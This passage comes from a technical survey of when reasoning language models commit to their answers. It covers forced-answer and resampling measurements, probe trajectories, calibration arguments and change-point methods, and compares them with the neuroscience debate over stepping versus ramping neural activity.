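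Scalena and colleagues instead choose the step with the largest single rise in confidence. This rule picks a step even if confidence climbs evenly, so using it requires evidence that one rise stands out. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The sample favors this result, because they had dropped traces in which reasoning raised confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5.

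*Drop the Act* (2026) defines commitment by comparing forced answers with the correct answer, so a model that settles on a wrong answer has no commitment point. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) avoids confusing commitment with correctness by measuring separately whether the model can give the correct answer at a certain point and whether its answer stays correct at every later point tested.

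The last switch is sensitive to brief changes in the answer. Datta and colleagues define a transient flip as a change that lasts at most three steps before the earlier answer returns. To remove such flips, they use hold-for-k smoothing, which keeps the previous answer until a new one has appeared k times in a row. The rule uses no future steps, so it can run while the model is writing. But it delays every real switch by k − 1 steps, and if the answer changes in the last k − 1 steps, the change never appears in the smoothed trajectory.

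### How often answers change

Datta and colleagues applied these definitions to four tasks, with 500 numeric problems and 1,000 examples of each other kind. For search queries, they counted two queries as the same answer if their vector representations were similar enough. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, with raw figures first and smoothed figures second:

| Task | Answer never changed | Switches per trace | Tokens after last switch |
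|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% / 67.0% | 3.59 / 0.61 | 555 / 867 |
| Numeric answer | 19.4% / 23.5% | 7.15 / 1.64 | 847 / 1,193 |
| Search query | 53.5% / 63.0% | 0.85 / 0.41 | 148 / 107 |
| Tool selection | 97.7% / 98.8% | 0.21 / 0.02 | 647 / 856 |

Their main results are that the answer changed in only 32% of queries and that the model wrote about 760 more tokens after the last switch. Both figures match the smoothed data. In the raw data, the answer changed in about 37% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 549 tokens after the last switch across the four tasks. The 32% also combines very different tasks. Tool choices almost never changed, while about three quarters of numeric answers did.

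The 760-token average seems to leave out traces with no switch. Including them would put nearly all the tool-selection tokens after the decision, but the reported smoothed share is 57%. If they are left out, the tool-selection figure rests on about a dozen traces, yet it makes up a quarter of the average.

On three harder benchmarks, between 33% and 67% of reasoning tokens came after the last smoothed switch. The share was highest on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Accuracy there was 5.2%, so most of those early answers were wrong. On the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, the share was 33% with smoothing and 16% without.

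If later reasoning rarely changes the answer, the model should be able to stop early. Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict whether the current forced answer was already the final one, then stopped the model when the probe was confident enough. On multiple-choice questions, a probe trained for that task saved 483 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, while stopping at random saved 513 tokens and lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. On numeric problems, a single probe trained on all the tasks saved 502 tokens and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, which is one question in a test set of 78.

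Larger savings came with much larger losses. The paper's main text reports a loss of roughly 4% when this general probe saves 1,000 tokens on numeric problems, but its appendix shows a loss of 7.7 points at 861 tokens saved and 19.2 points at 1,048. Random stopping lost 21.8 points at 952 tokens, so the probe had little advantage left at that level.

A stable forced answer also doesn't mean the remaining reasoning is useless. *VERS* (2026) tested this on 387 questions by waiting until four forced answers in a row agreed, typically after about 540 tokens. Returning that answer gave 39.5% accuracy, while letting the model continue thinking gave about 53%. But when the model stopped thinking at the same point and wrote its response normally, it got 49.4%. Most of the loss therefore came from the extraction method. The extra thinking added 3.9 points overall, and 7.1 points on questions where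 the settled answer was wrong.

### The answer now and the eventual answer

Zhou and colleagues turn this difference into a formal distinction. At step t of a trace, they define two probabilities:

π_t = the chance that an answer forced now is correct

Φ_t = the chance that the final answer will be correct if the model continues

They call π_t the commitment and Φ_t the verdict, which is the outcome probability with "correct" as the outcome. Two traces can both have a verdict of 0.5 while the first trace's current answer has a 0.75 chance of being right and the second's has a 0.25 chance. Stopping would help the first trace and hurt the second, but a probe that perfectly predicted the final outcome could not distinguish the two.

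The two probabilities also change in different ways. The commitment can have a predictable trend, which Zhou and colleagues call drift:

b_t = the expected value of π_(t+1) − π_t, given the trace so far

Drift is positive when the next step is expected to improve the current answer and negative when it is expected to worsen it. The verdict has no drift (it is a martingale), because it already accounts for everything the model might do next. If the verdict is 0.6 now and the next step will move it to either 0.9 or 0.3, those two moves must be equally likely.

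At the end of the trace, the current answer is the final answer, so the two probabilities meet. The gap between them at any earlier step must therefore equal the drift still to come, with the sign reversed:

π_t − Φ_t = −(expected sum of b_t, b_(t+1), … up to the end)

The curve of a perfectly calibrated outcome probe is flat when averaged over all traces. The average rises only when researchers select traces that ended in the outcome, and it falls for the other traces. The average for a probe trained to predict forced answers need not be flat, and it can rise simply because the model is making progress.

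Zhou and colleagues measured the gap by giving competition maths problems to a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and forcing an answer every 512 tokens. They found 379 traces with a correct forced answer within the first 2,048 tokens, and ran four new continuations from the first such point in each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points on average. At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the correct answer. The losses were concentrated in a few problems. At the 12 points where the original trace had ended wrong, 47.9% of new continuations ended right, compared with 98.0% elsewhere.

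The answer was already correct at each of these points, so further reasoning could lower accuracy but not raise it. The drop of 3.6 percentage points therefore measures how often further reasoning turns a right answer wrong, but not how often it corrects a wrong one.

A second experiment made the two probabilities diverge. At 90 of the points, the researchers inserted a sentence in which the model appeared to notice an error and proposed a wrong answer. This changed the forced answer in most cases. Immediately after the insertion, it was correct only 32.2% of the time and repeated the planted answer 64.4% of the time. When the model could continue, it ended up correct in 93.6% of runs, almost the same as the 94.4% without the planted sentence.

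Zhou and colleagues also explain why longer reasoning can appear to make answers worse. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the 1.5-billion-parameter model's unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points, but when the same traces were followed from one checkpoint to the next, their accuracy rose by 8.5 points. The overall figure fell because easier problems finished and left the sample, which lowered it by 16.8 points. Probe trajectories averaged by token count can be distorted in the same way.

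Even a stopping rule with access to the correct answers would have gained only 1.8 points for this model and 2.5 for a 7-billion-parameter one, though it would have saved 39% of the tokens. These results cover mathematics and models of up to 8 billion parameters. The token limit also affects the conclusion, since 44% of the smaller model's traces hit a limit of 4,096 tokens, compared with 11% at 16,384.

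### One trace with several commitment points

The following trace is an invented, shortened version of the binary-digits problem. The forced-answer column gives the more likely answer and, in brackets, the chance of getting 19. The next column gives the share of 100 continuations that end with 19.

| Step | Text | Forced answer | Continuations ending in 19 | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (prompt only) | 20 (0.10) | 0.55 | N/A |
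| 1 | I need the number of bits in 66666, base 16. | 20 (0.10) | 0.55 | N/A |
| 2 | Each base-16 digit takes four bits. | 20 (0.08) | 0.50 | N/A |
| 3 | Five digits make 20 bits. | 20 (0.03) | 0.40 | 20 |
| 4 | Let me check by converting to decimal. | 20 (0.05) | 0.92 | N/A |
| 5 | The sum comes to 419,430. | 20 (0.30) | 0.96 | N/A |
| 6 | That lies between 2^18 and 2^19. | 19 (0.90) | 0.99 | N/A |
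| 7 | So it has 19 bits. | 19 (0.97) | 0.99 | 19 |
| 8 | The sum is right. | 19 (0.98) | 1.00 | 19 |
| 9 | But five digits of four bits make 20. | 20 (0.45) | 0.99 | N/A |
| 10 | The first 6 is 110, with no leading zero, so 19. | 19 (0.99) | 1.00 | 19 |

The outcome probability jumps sharply at step 4, when the model decides to check its work, and stays above 98% from step 6 on. The forced answer first becomes 19 at step 6, when the chance of 19 also rises most. With hold-for-3 smoothing, the switch registers at step 8. In the raw trajectory, the last-switch index is 9, so the final answer is in place only from step 10. The reader first reports 19 at step 7, withdraws it at step 9, and reports it again at step 10.

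Between steps 4 and 6, the outcome is nearly fixed but the model hasn't worked out the result, as in the long multiplication mentioned earlier. At step 4 the commitment is 0.05 and the verdict is 0.92, so the expected remaining drift is +0.87. A probe for eventual success might already work at this point.

The one-step gap between the forced answer and the reader's answer is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks. Step 6 contains everything needed to work out the answer, but the reader is instructed not to work it out. The model may be doing the remaining arithmetic only because the researcher forces it to answer.

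The dip at step 9 resembles the planted-error experiment. The text has just mentioned 20, and the forced answer matches it, but 99 of 100 continuations still end with 19. Dating the decision to step 10 would mistake a brief effect of the wording for a change in the decision. Smoothing removes the dip but dates the switch two steps late.

The first six forced answers are all 20, which looks like an early decision, but by step 4 the model has become very likely to reach 19. A rule that stops after four matching answers would return 20 by that step at the latest.

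## What kind of process produces what kind of curve

The shape of a curve can show how a model decides only if different processes produce different shapes. The outcome probability and a probe's output respond to different things. For a fixed model and prompt, the only randomness in a trace comes from sampling tokens, so the outcome probability changes only when a sampled token affects the ending. It stays the same during a calculation that the model always gets right. A probe reads the hidden state, so its output can also change when the network computes something that the text already implied.

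These are the curves to expect on a single trace, assuming the probe reads the outcome well:

| Process | Outcome probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt fixes the outcome | Flat, near 0 or 1 | Flat from the start |
| Evidence adds up bit by bit | Noisy rise or fall | Noisy ramp in log-odds |
| One inference decides | Step if the model could have missed it, otherwise flat | Step |
| A sampled token decides | Step at that token | Step just after the draw |
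| The model revises its answer | Reversal if it might not have revised, otherwise flat | Reversal |
| The model computes the conclusion at the end | Flat if the calculation is reliable | Late rise |

### Flat curves and ramps

Some behaviour is predictable from the prompt. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) reports that hidden states predict a range of behaviours, including declining to answer a question and breaking a required format, before the model produces any output. Flat curves also occur in resampling. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* gave GPT-3.5 seven tasks with 30 questions each, and the share of traces with at least one abrupt change ranged from zero on a coin-flip puzzle to 63% on a puzzle about the last letters of names. In most traces without a change, one answer remained highly probable throughout. A curve that stays flat at 0.5 means instead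 that the outcome is still open or that the probe can't read it.

The idea of a ramp comes from research on perception. In a typical experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of dots, some of which move in the same direction, and gets a reward for looking that way. Howard, Luzardo and Tiganj (2018), in *Evidence accumulation in a Laplace domain decision space*, set out the standard account of such choices, which in simplified notation is:

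L_t = L_0 + e_1 + e_2 + … + e_t, where e_i = log(P(d_i | A) / P(d_i | B))

L_t is the log-odds of A against B, the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. It starts at L_0, and each observation d_i raises it if d_i is more likely under A and lowers it if d_i is more likely under B. In the diffusion model, the most widely used version, each observation adds a normally distributed random number with a fixed average, called the drift rate. The animal responds when the total reaches an upper or lower bound.

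The score of a linear probe, before the sigmoid, is also a log-odds. If a reasoning model worked this way, the score would tend upwards in traces heading for A and downwards in traces heading for B, but it would be very noisy. If L_0 is 0, the additions are independent and normally distributed, and the total is a correct log-odds, then the total's variance must be twice its average. By the time the traces heading for A average a log-odds of 4 (a probability of 0.98), the standard deviation is 2.8. With no bounds to stop the process, about one in 13 of those traces would still favour B. A smooth, straight ramp is therefore evidence against this account.

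The analogy is also loose because the monkey keeps getting new evidence from the screen, while a reasoning model usually gets nothing new after the prompt. The model's "evidence" would have to be intermediate results in its own text, which depend heavily on one another.

Even in animals, a gradual process doesn't always produce gradual signals. Howard and colleagues describe an experiment in which mice ran along a virtual corridor and had to turn towards the side that had shown more visual cues. Neurons in one brain region fired in sequence, each at its own stage of the decision. A probe that picked up one such signal would show a bump while the accumulation continued steadily.

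### Steps, reversals and late rises

In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the outcome probability of a correct answer, which they call the potential, for six models on problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. They used 128 continuations per point. Their statistics cover only traces that ended correctly, on problems that the model sometimes got wrong.

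Depending on the model, 36 to 62% of these traces had a sharp rise. In one trace, Qwen2.5-7B's potential rose when the model identified a problem's symmetry in x and y, when it found the root of a cubic equation, and at a calculation that looks routine. The size of a rise therefore depends on how often the model's other attempts fail at that point, and the reasoning there may not impress a human reader.

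Sharp drops occurred in 5 to 41% of the traces, often where the model started an unproductive approach. Bachmann and colleagues say that these drops are more common in reasoning models, but their figures are mixed. The rate was 18% for the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, and 33% and 40% for two non-reasoning Llama models.

In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of every answer, because a drop in the correct answer's probability doesn't show which answer gained. They used sixteen open-weight models and four sets of questions, and named the reversals after what happens to the correct answer. In a "rescue" it starts behind and ends in the lead, and in an "escape" the reverse happens. In a "detour" it leads at the start and the end but falls behind in between, as 19 did in the invented trace about binary digits. They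 also counted how often the lead changes and how often it returns to an answer that led before.

These shapes vary widely even for one model. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues define commitment as the point where one answer's probability reaches a set threshold, such as 80%, and stays above it. They measured that point as a fraction of the trace and found that about 64% of its variance was between traces from the same model on the same task. A model's typical curve is therefore a poor guide to any one of its traces.

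In up to 20% of the correct traces in Bachmann and colleagues, the potential stayed near zero and then rose sharply at the end. They attribute nearly all of these late spikes to guessing, and the trace sometimes includes an explicit statement that the answer is a guess. The rate was highest for Qwen2.5-1.5B and zero for Qwen3-32B.

A probe can show the same late rise when the model is doing a reliable calculation, such as the long multiplication mentioned earlier. Resampling from the middle of the trace would distinguish this case from a guess.

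### When the sampler makes the choice

In one example from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, GPT-3.5 had to identify an actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. Token 34 was "Mia", and from then on nearly all the probability was on the wrong answer, Mia Sara.

The reading from a probe trained to predict the final answer would probably jump at this token too. If both names have a real chance, the hidden state just before sampling can contain only their probabilities, because a random number generator outside the network picks the name. The next hidden state contains the chosen name, and attention makes it available at every later position.

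The outcome probability before the draw is an average over the possible next tokens w:

p_before = sum over w of P(w) × p_after(w)

A physics question in the same study shows the size of the effect. At the start of the numerical answer, "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%. If "9" always led to the answer 9.8 and "8" always led to 8.9, the chance of ending with 9.8 would be between 54% and 71% before the token was sampled, depending on where the other possible tokens led. Sampling "9" would raise that chance to 100%, while sampling "8" would lower it to 0%.

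The probe would jump even if the network had only registered the digit. The jump would correctly time the change in outcome, but the sampler would have made the choice, and the probe would only be detecting the word. A researcher can test for this by replacing the word with the alternative and running the network again. If the reading switches with the word, the word determines the choice, and a text baseline that includes the new word should also jump. If the reading stays where it was, the network had a preference that the word didn't override.

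Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, found a similar turning point in Llama-3.2 3B. The model was asked for the profit or loss on a book sold for 25.75, given that selling it for 27.50 makes a 10% profit. It correctly worked out a cost of 25.00, which makes the answer a 3% profit, but then wrote "Now, we can calculate the loss". At the word "loss", the outcome distribution swung to "3% loss". Adding a vector to the model's hidden states could fairly often steer it to the right answer before that word, but almost never after it.

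They also tested whether a hidden state contains the probabilities of the different endings. A linear probe on a single Llama hidden state predicted the outcome distribution with an error of 0.11, where 0 is perfect. The error was 0.19 with hidden states from Gemma-2 2B, a different model reading the same text, and 0.85 for a baseline that always gave the majority answer. This suggests that Llama's hidden states contain information about its own likely endings beyond the meaning of the words. The evidence is thin, though, because the test tokens seem to come from the same ten traces as the training tokens, where neighbouring states are alike, and because Gemma is the smaller model.

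The deciding token can look trivial. In one word problem in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, the most likely answer depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or "by". Such forks are more common than steps in a curve. On average, depending on the task, a trace had only a 13 to 33% chance of reaching its end without sampling a token that would have sharply changed the outcome distribution. Most of these forks produce no visible step in the curve for the trace that was written, because if a token with a 5% chance would reverse the outcome, sampling one of the usual tokens instead moves the outcome probability by at most 0.05.

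### Why a calibrated forecast has no foreseeable trend

The averaging formula applies at every token, which is why the outcome probability has no drift. With p_t as the outcome probability given everything up to token t:

E[p_(t+1) − p_t | everything up to t] = 0

If p were certain to climb from 0.5 to 0.9 over the next ten steps, the chance of the outcome would already be 0.9. A predictable ramp is therefore not a calibrated forecast of the outcome. It could still be a good measure of the chance that a forced answer is correct.

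The formula also limits how often the outcome probability can rise sharply. It can jump from 0.2 to 0.8 in at most a quarter of the possible continuations, because otherwise the average across them would exceed 0.2. A large rise therefore means that the model continued in a way it usually doesn't from that point.

A single trace can still have a smooth ramp when the model is not weighing anything. Suppose a proof has 50 steps, the model has a 2% chance of a fatal slip at each, and it succeeds if it never slips. The probability of success starts at 0.98^50, or 0.36. Each step without a slip raises it a little, to 0.60 at the halfway point and 1 at the end, while a slip drops it to zero. Every successful trace therefore has the same smooth ramp. The failed traces distinguish this process from gradual weighing, because they follow the same ramp until the slip and then drop to zero.

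The rule holds for probabilities but not for log-odds, as Zhou and colleagues point out. If a forecast of 0.8 will move to 0.9 or 0.7 with equal chances, the expected probability stays at 0.8. But the log-odds is 1.39 now and will be 2.20 or 0.85, an average of 1.52. An upward trend in a probe's raw score can therefore be consistent with calibration, so researchers should convert scores to probabilities before testing for drift.

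A probe can also break the rule by losing information. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is a fair coin flip and an early signal matches it 80% of the time. The first readout contains the signal, so the calibrated forecast is 0.8 or 0.2. The second contains nothing useful, so the forecast is 0.5. The last contains the outcome. Each forecast is correct given what its readout contains, but the move from 0.8 to 0.5 is entirely foreseeable. A forecast that also used all the earlier readings would stay at 0.8. A single-token readout could lose information this way at tokens where the hidden state has little to do with the answer.

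Ordinary probe errors also produce predictable changes. Even if a probe is never off by more than 0.05, its errors alone can produce an expected change of up to 0.1 per step, and a good AUROC doesn't guarantee errors that small. In practice the violations are large. Zhou and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a 1.5-billion-parameter model's final answer would be correct, then trained a small network to predict the next change in the probe's reading. They estimated that the predictable part made up 42% of the probe's squared movement, compared with zero for an exact forecast. The figure was 33% for a probe of the forced answer, whose reading can drift predictably even without error. Estimation noise inflates both numbers. Adding the average of the earlier hidden states to the input lowered the 42% to 36%, which doesn't settle whether the predictability came from lost information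 or ordinary error.

### Why curves grouped by outcome spread apart

Researchers often plot one average curve for traces that ended in a tool call, say, and another for those that didn't. Even with a perfectly calibrated forecast, these curves have to separate. Let Y be 1 if the trace ends in the outcome and 0 otherwise. Among traces with a forecast of p, a share p ends with Y = 1, so high forecasts are over-represented in that group:

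E[p_t | Y = 1] = E[p_t × Y] / P(Y = 1) = E[p_t²] / E[p_t]

Suppose every trace starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability at the first step. The average of p² is then (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34, and dividing by the average of p, which is 0.5, gives 0.68. The curve for traces that end in the outcome rises from 0.50 to 0.68, the curve for the others falls to 0.32, and the average over all traces stays at 0.50.

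If m is the overall share of traces that end in the outcome, the gap between the two curves is Var(p_t) / (m(1 − m)). In the example this is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. The variance of a forecast that uses all the text so far can't shrink as the text grows, so the gap can't narrow.

Bachmann and colleagues prove the half of this result that concerns correct traces, whose average potential never falls. They take it to reflect an intuition that the chain of thought accumulates evidence, but it follows from sorting the traces by how they ended and would hold even if one coin flip settled each trace. The erratic curves of single traces, which they describe as going against the result, are consistent with it because it constrains only the average.

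Comparing the two groups can still show whether the probe is miscalibrated. If 20% of traces end in a tool call and their average reading climbs from 0.2 to 0.6, a calibrated probe's average for the other 80% has to fall from 0.2 to 0.1. If both curves rise, the probe is not calibrated.

### One curve, two rival answers

A reading of 0.5 for "yes" against "no" could mean that the model hasn't worked anything out or that it has strong support for both answers. If the network produces a score for each answer, softmax depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 0 and 0 give the same probability of 0.5 as scores of 6 and 6.

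When there are more than two possible answers, a summary of uncertainty can also hide a change in the leading answer. If the answer 12 has a probability of 0.7, 18 has 0.2 and 24 has 0.1, the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out the probabilities are, is 0.80. If 12 and 18 then swap probabilities, the entropy is still 0.80, although 18 is now the leading answer. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues proved that an entropy curve can't in general identify the underlying distributions, and they found pairs of real traces with similar entropy curves but different movements between answers.

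In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for rival answers in models that reason without words. The models, trained with the Coconut and CODI methods, go through six latent steps before answering, and each step is a hidden state. The researchers ran the models several times on yes-or-no questions and kept the questions that got both answers. At each latent step, they measured the support for "yes" and "no" and used the smaller value as a superposition score. The score is close to 0 when one answer dominates and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when both have equal support.

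Li and colleagues measured support for the two answers in two ways and got different results. When they scored both answers in a fixed answer template, much like a forced answer, the superposition score was low at every step, as if the model had committed early. When they used a probe on the latent state, the score was much higher and dropped only at the final step. They conclude that the output leans towards one answer early while the hidden states keep both available until late.

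The probe result doesn't establish this, because the high early superposition scores could come from latent states that support both answers or from states that support neither. The paper's appendix describes the probe as a logistic regression, trained separately for each step on equal numbers of runs for each answer. If a latent state contained no information about the answer, this probe would output about 0.5, which gives the maximum superposition score. The main text describes a different probe, which turns the latent state into next-token probabilities, but two equal probabilities would be just as ambiguous.

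Sampling may also affect the curve. Coconut feeds each latent state back in as the next input without sampling a token. Unless something else adds randomness, every run of the same question goes through identical latent states, and the runs can only diverge when the model samples the words of its answer. In that case, a probe on the latent steps could not predict which runs will end in "yes".

The low scores from the answer template are also weaker evidence of commitment than they seem, because a low score shows that one answer dominates but not that the run ends with it. To tell rival answers from an undecided state, researchers would need to measure support for each answer separately, so that it can be high for both or low for both. The label for such a measure can't simply be the run's final answer, since every run ends with only one.

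## Telling a gradual decision from an abrupt one in data

Suppose the probe reading in each of 100 traces jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 between two neighbouring tokens. The jumps come at random times, spread evenly over the trace. A quarter of the way through, about 25 traces have jumped, so the average reading is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. Halfway through it is 0.5, and at three quarters it is 0.7. The average rises in a straight line from 0.1 to 0.9, although no trace has a reading between those two values.

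When every trace makes the same jump once, the average curve follows the cumulative distribution of the jump times. The curve is S-shaped if most jumps come near the middle of the trace, and it rises quickly and then levels off if most come early. The shape of the average curve shows when the traces change, but not how quickly each trace changes.

The spread between traces is more informative. Halfway through the example, half the readings are 0.1 and half are 0.9, for a standard deviation of 0.4. If all the traces had risen steadily together, every reading would be near 0.5 and the standard deviation near zero. A histogram of the readings at a few positions is therefore an easy first check, but it can't distinguish abrupt jumps from quick ramps at different times, which also produce readings mostly near 0.1 and 0.9.

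### Axes, bins and saturation

Plotting position as a percentage of the trace changes how fast a decision seems to happen. A change that takes 40 tokens covers 10% of a 400-token trace but 1% of a 4,000-token one. If a researcher counts any change that covers less than 5% of the trace as abrupt, the same 40-token change is gradual in the short trace and abrupt in the long one. Where harder questions produce longer traces, decisions on them will look more abrupt even if they take the same number of tokens. It helps to report the length of a change in tokens as well as in percent.

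Wide bins hide the difference between a gradual decision and an abrupt one. In a 4,000-token trace, a bin covering 5% of the trace holds 200 tokens. If the probe reading jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 after the first 60 tokens in a bin, the bin's average is 0.66, and the plot shows two smaller rises, from 0.1 to 0.66 and then to 0.9. A steady climb over 150 tokens inside the same bin would produce much the same plot.

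The sigmoid also distorts the shape of a trace, because it flattens near 0 and 1. Suppose a probe's score rises steadily from −8 to 8. The probability goes from 0.1 to 0.9 while the score moves from −2.2 to 2.2, which takes 27% of the trace. More than a third of the trace at each end looks nearly flat, so the steady rise resembles an abrupt switch. The sigmoid can also hide a real jump. If the score jumps from 3 to 8, the probability only moves from 0.95 to 0.9997, which is hard to see on a plot.

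Plotting single traces in log-odds, which for a linear probe means the score before the sigmoid, avoids this. (Tests of calibration still need probabilities.)

Log-odds work less well for resampled outcomes. If all 100 continuations end the same way, the log-odds is infinite. A common fix adds half a count to each outcome, but then going from 99 to 100 continuations with the same outcome raises the log-odds by 1.1, while going from 50 to 51 raises it by 0.04. One continuation near the end of the scale can therefore look like a large jump, so fitting a statistical model to the counts is safer.

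### The dispute over steps and ramps in neurons

Neuroscientists have argued about the averaging error for years. When monkeys judge the direction of moving dots, the average firing rate of many neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal cortex, ramps up before one choice and down before the other. Many researchers took this ramp to be the running total of the evidence. *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making* (Latimer, Yates and colleagues, 2015) tested whether firing rates ramp on single trials at all.

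They fitted two models to 40 neurons whose average firing rates ramped. The ramping model is a version of the diffusion model, with an upper bound and a drift rate set by the strength of the motion. In the stepping model, the firing rate jumps once, at a random time, from an undecided level to a high or a low one. They fitted both models without using the monkey's choices. The stepping model fitted 31 of the 40 neurons better on a measure that penalises complexity. The evidence strongly favoured stepping in 25 neurons and ramping in 6.

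When Latimer and colleagues lined up the trials by their inferred step times, the average rate was flat on both sides of a sharp jump. They point out that this pattern doesn't by itself rule out ramping, so they relied on the model comparison instead. Critics challenged the details of the ramping model.

In a comment on the study, Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) objected that it allowed the step to happen at any time but required the ramp to start at a fixed time. They estimated that the monkey used between 70 and 310 milliseconds of motion in trials lasting 500 to 1,000 milliseconds. A short ramp with a variable start would then look like a step.

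In some experiments, a monkey saw a sequence of shapes, each worth a known amount of evidence. Firing rates changed by a graded amount after each shape, and late shapes had as much effect as early ones. If each neuron's firing rate had stepped only once, later shapes should have had less effect on average, because more neurons would already have stepped.

Another problem was that the ramping model had an upper bound but no lower one. On trials with strong evidence against a neuron's preferred direction, the model's firing rate fell to nearly zero, while real neurons level off at around 10 spikes per second. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, simulated data from the ramping model and ran the published comparison on it. The comparison correctly favoured ramping in all but one of the simulated data sets. When they added 10 spikes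 per second to every firing rate, it strongly favoured stepping, even though every data set still came from a ramp.

The original team then tested a ramping model with a baseline firing rate. Latimer, Huk and Pillow report in *No cause for pause* (2017) that the stepping and ramping models now each fitted roughly half of the neurons better. They maintain that their original conclusions stand. Zoltowski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, found a similar split, but for many neurons the fitted ramp was so noisy that it was hard to distinguish from a series of jumps. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements*, a study of dopamine signals before such movements, also classified about half of its single trials as steps and half as ramps,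 though its other evidence favoured ramps.

Better recordings changed the debate more than better statistics did. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) recorded up to 203 LIP neurons at once and combined them into one signal per trial, much as a linear probe combines the numbers in a hidden state. On single trials, the signal changed gradually. Its variance grew over time, and the correlations between its values at different times were close to those of a random walk.

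The variance and correlations are weaker evidence of a gradual decision than they seem, because abrupt jumps can produce the same values. The visibly gradual single trials are better evidence. Suppose each trial stays at 0 until a random time, spread evenly over a period of length T, and then jumps to +1 or −1 with equal probability. By time t, a share t/T of the trials has jumped, so the variance is t/T, which grows linearly as it does in a random walk. The correlation between an earlier time s and a later time t is √(s/t), also as in a random walk, so no test based only on variances and correlations can distinguish the two processes. Latimer, Huk and Pillow similarly found that such an analysis did not reliably separate ramping from stepping in their data.

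Stine, Trautmann and colleagues (2023) give a real example of the averaging error in *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*. They recorded from LIP and from the superior colliculus, a midbrain area involved in triggering eye movements. Activity averaged across trials was similar in the two areas, but on single trials LIP activity drifted while the colliculus fired in bursts. In 10.4% of trials, a burst occurred without an eye movement, and these bursts disappeared from the average because they came at different times.

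Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, estimated the forces acting on the decision signal directly from neural recordings instead of choosing between two fixed models. The signal moved smoothly towards the correct choice but had to cross a barrier to reach the wrong one. Correct and mistaken decisions can have different dynamics in the same system, so pooling them would obscure both.

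### What carries over to language models

The bias that Zylberberg and Shadlen found could easily recur with probe trajectories. If a ramp model has to start at the first token, or can't level off, a step model may fit better for reasons unrelated to how abrupt the decision was. Simulating data from both models and running the comparison on it is a useful check, but only if the simulated curves share the awkward features of the real ones.

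A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of thousands of activations, so a smooth rise could come from many components that each switch abruptly at a different token. Latimer and colleagues raised the same possibility for groups of neurons.

Neuroscientists have to infer a firing rate from scattered spikes, while researchers can read a language model's hidden state in full and get essentially the same reading when they run the same text again. The fluctuation between tokens mostly reflects differences between words and punctuation marks, so a noise model designed for spikes isn't justified here. Researchers can also restart a language model from any token, which is impossible with a monkey. But monkey experiments control when the evidence arrives and repeat the same stimulus many times, whereas every sampled reasoning trace has different intermediate steps at different positions.

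The best check to borrow may be one from *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Rats heard clicks on both sides and had to turn towards the side with more. The researchers used neural activity to estimate when the rat committed to a choice on each trial, and these times varied widely. In the behavioural data, clicks affected the choice only if they came before the estimated time. The equivalent for a language model is to locate the change with a probe, then alter the text before and after that point and see which alterations affect the outcome.

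### Change points in resampled outcomes

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, published in December 2024, introduced a way to detect abrupt changes without a probe. The method starts with one response that GPT-3.5 generates by always picking the most likely token. At each position in that response, it takes up to ten possible next tokens with a probability of at least 5% and samples 30 continuations from each. Weighting the final answers by the token probabilities gives an outcome distribution o_t for every position. Analysing one response takes about a million tokens.

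The method then reduces each distribution to one number, its distance from the distribution at the start:

y_t = √(sum over answers k of (o_t,k − o_0,k)²)

A Bayesian change-point model splits the curve y_t into segments, fits a separate straight line to each, and estimates how many breaks there are and where. The paper counts an answer as having an abrupt change if the model finds one or more breaks at least nine times as probable as none.

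To find turns that the model could have taken but didn't, the paper uses survival analysis, a method for studying the time until an event. The hazard h_t is the total probability of the next tokens that would shift the outcome distribution by more than 0.6. With two answers, that is roughly a move from 0.50 to 0.92. Survival is the chance of getting to position t without sampling such a token:

S_t = (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_t)

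(The paper prints one minus the product of the hazards, which would stay close to 1 and doesn't match its falling curves.) A hazard of just 1% per token leaves a survival of 0.22 after 150 tokens. These were the results for the seven tasks:

| Task | Answers with an abrupt change | Average survival to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip puzzle | 0% | 0.20 |
| Last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| Maths, multiple choice (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
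| Maths word problems (GSM8k) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Multi-step trivia (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
| Story with a choice of endings | 7% | 0.27 |

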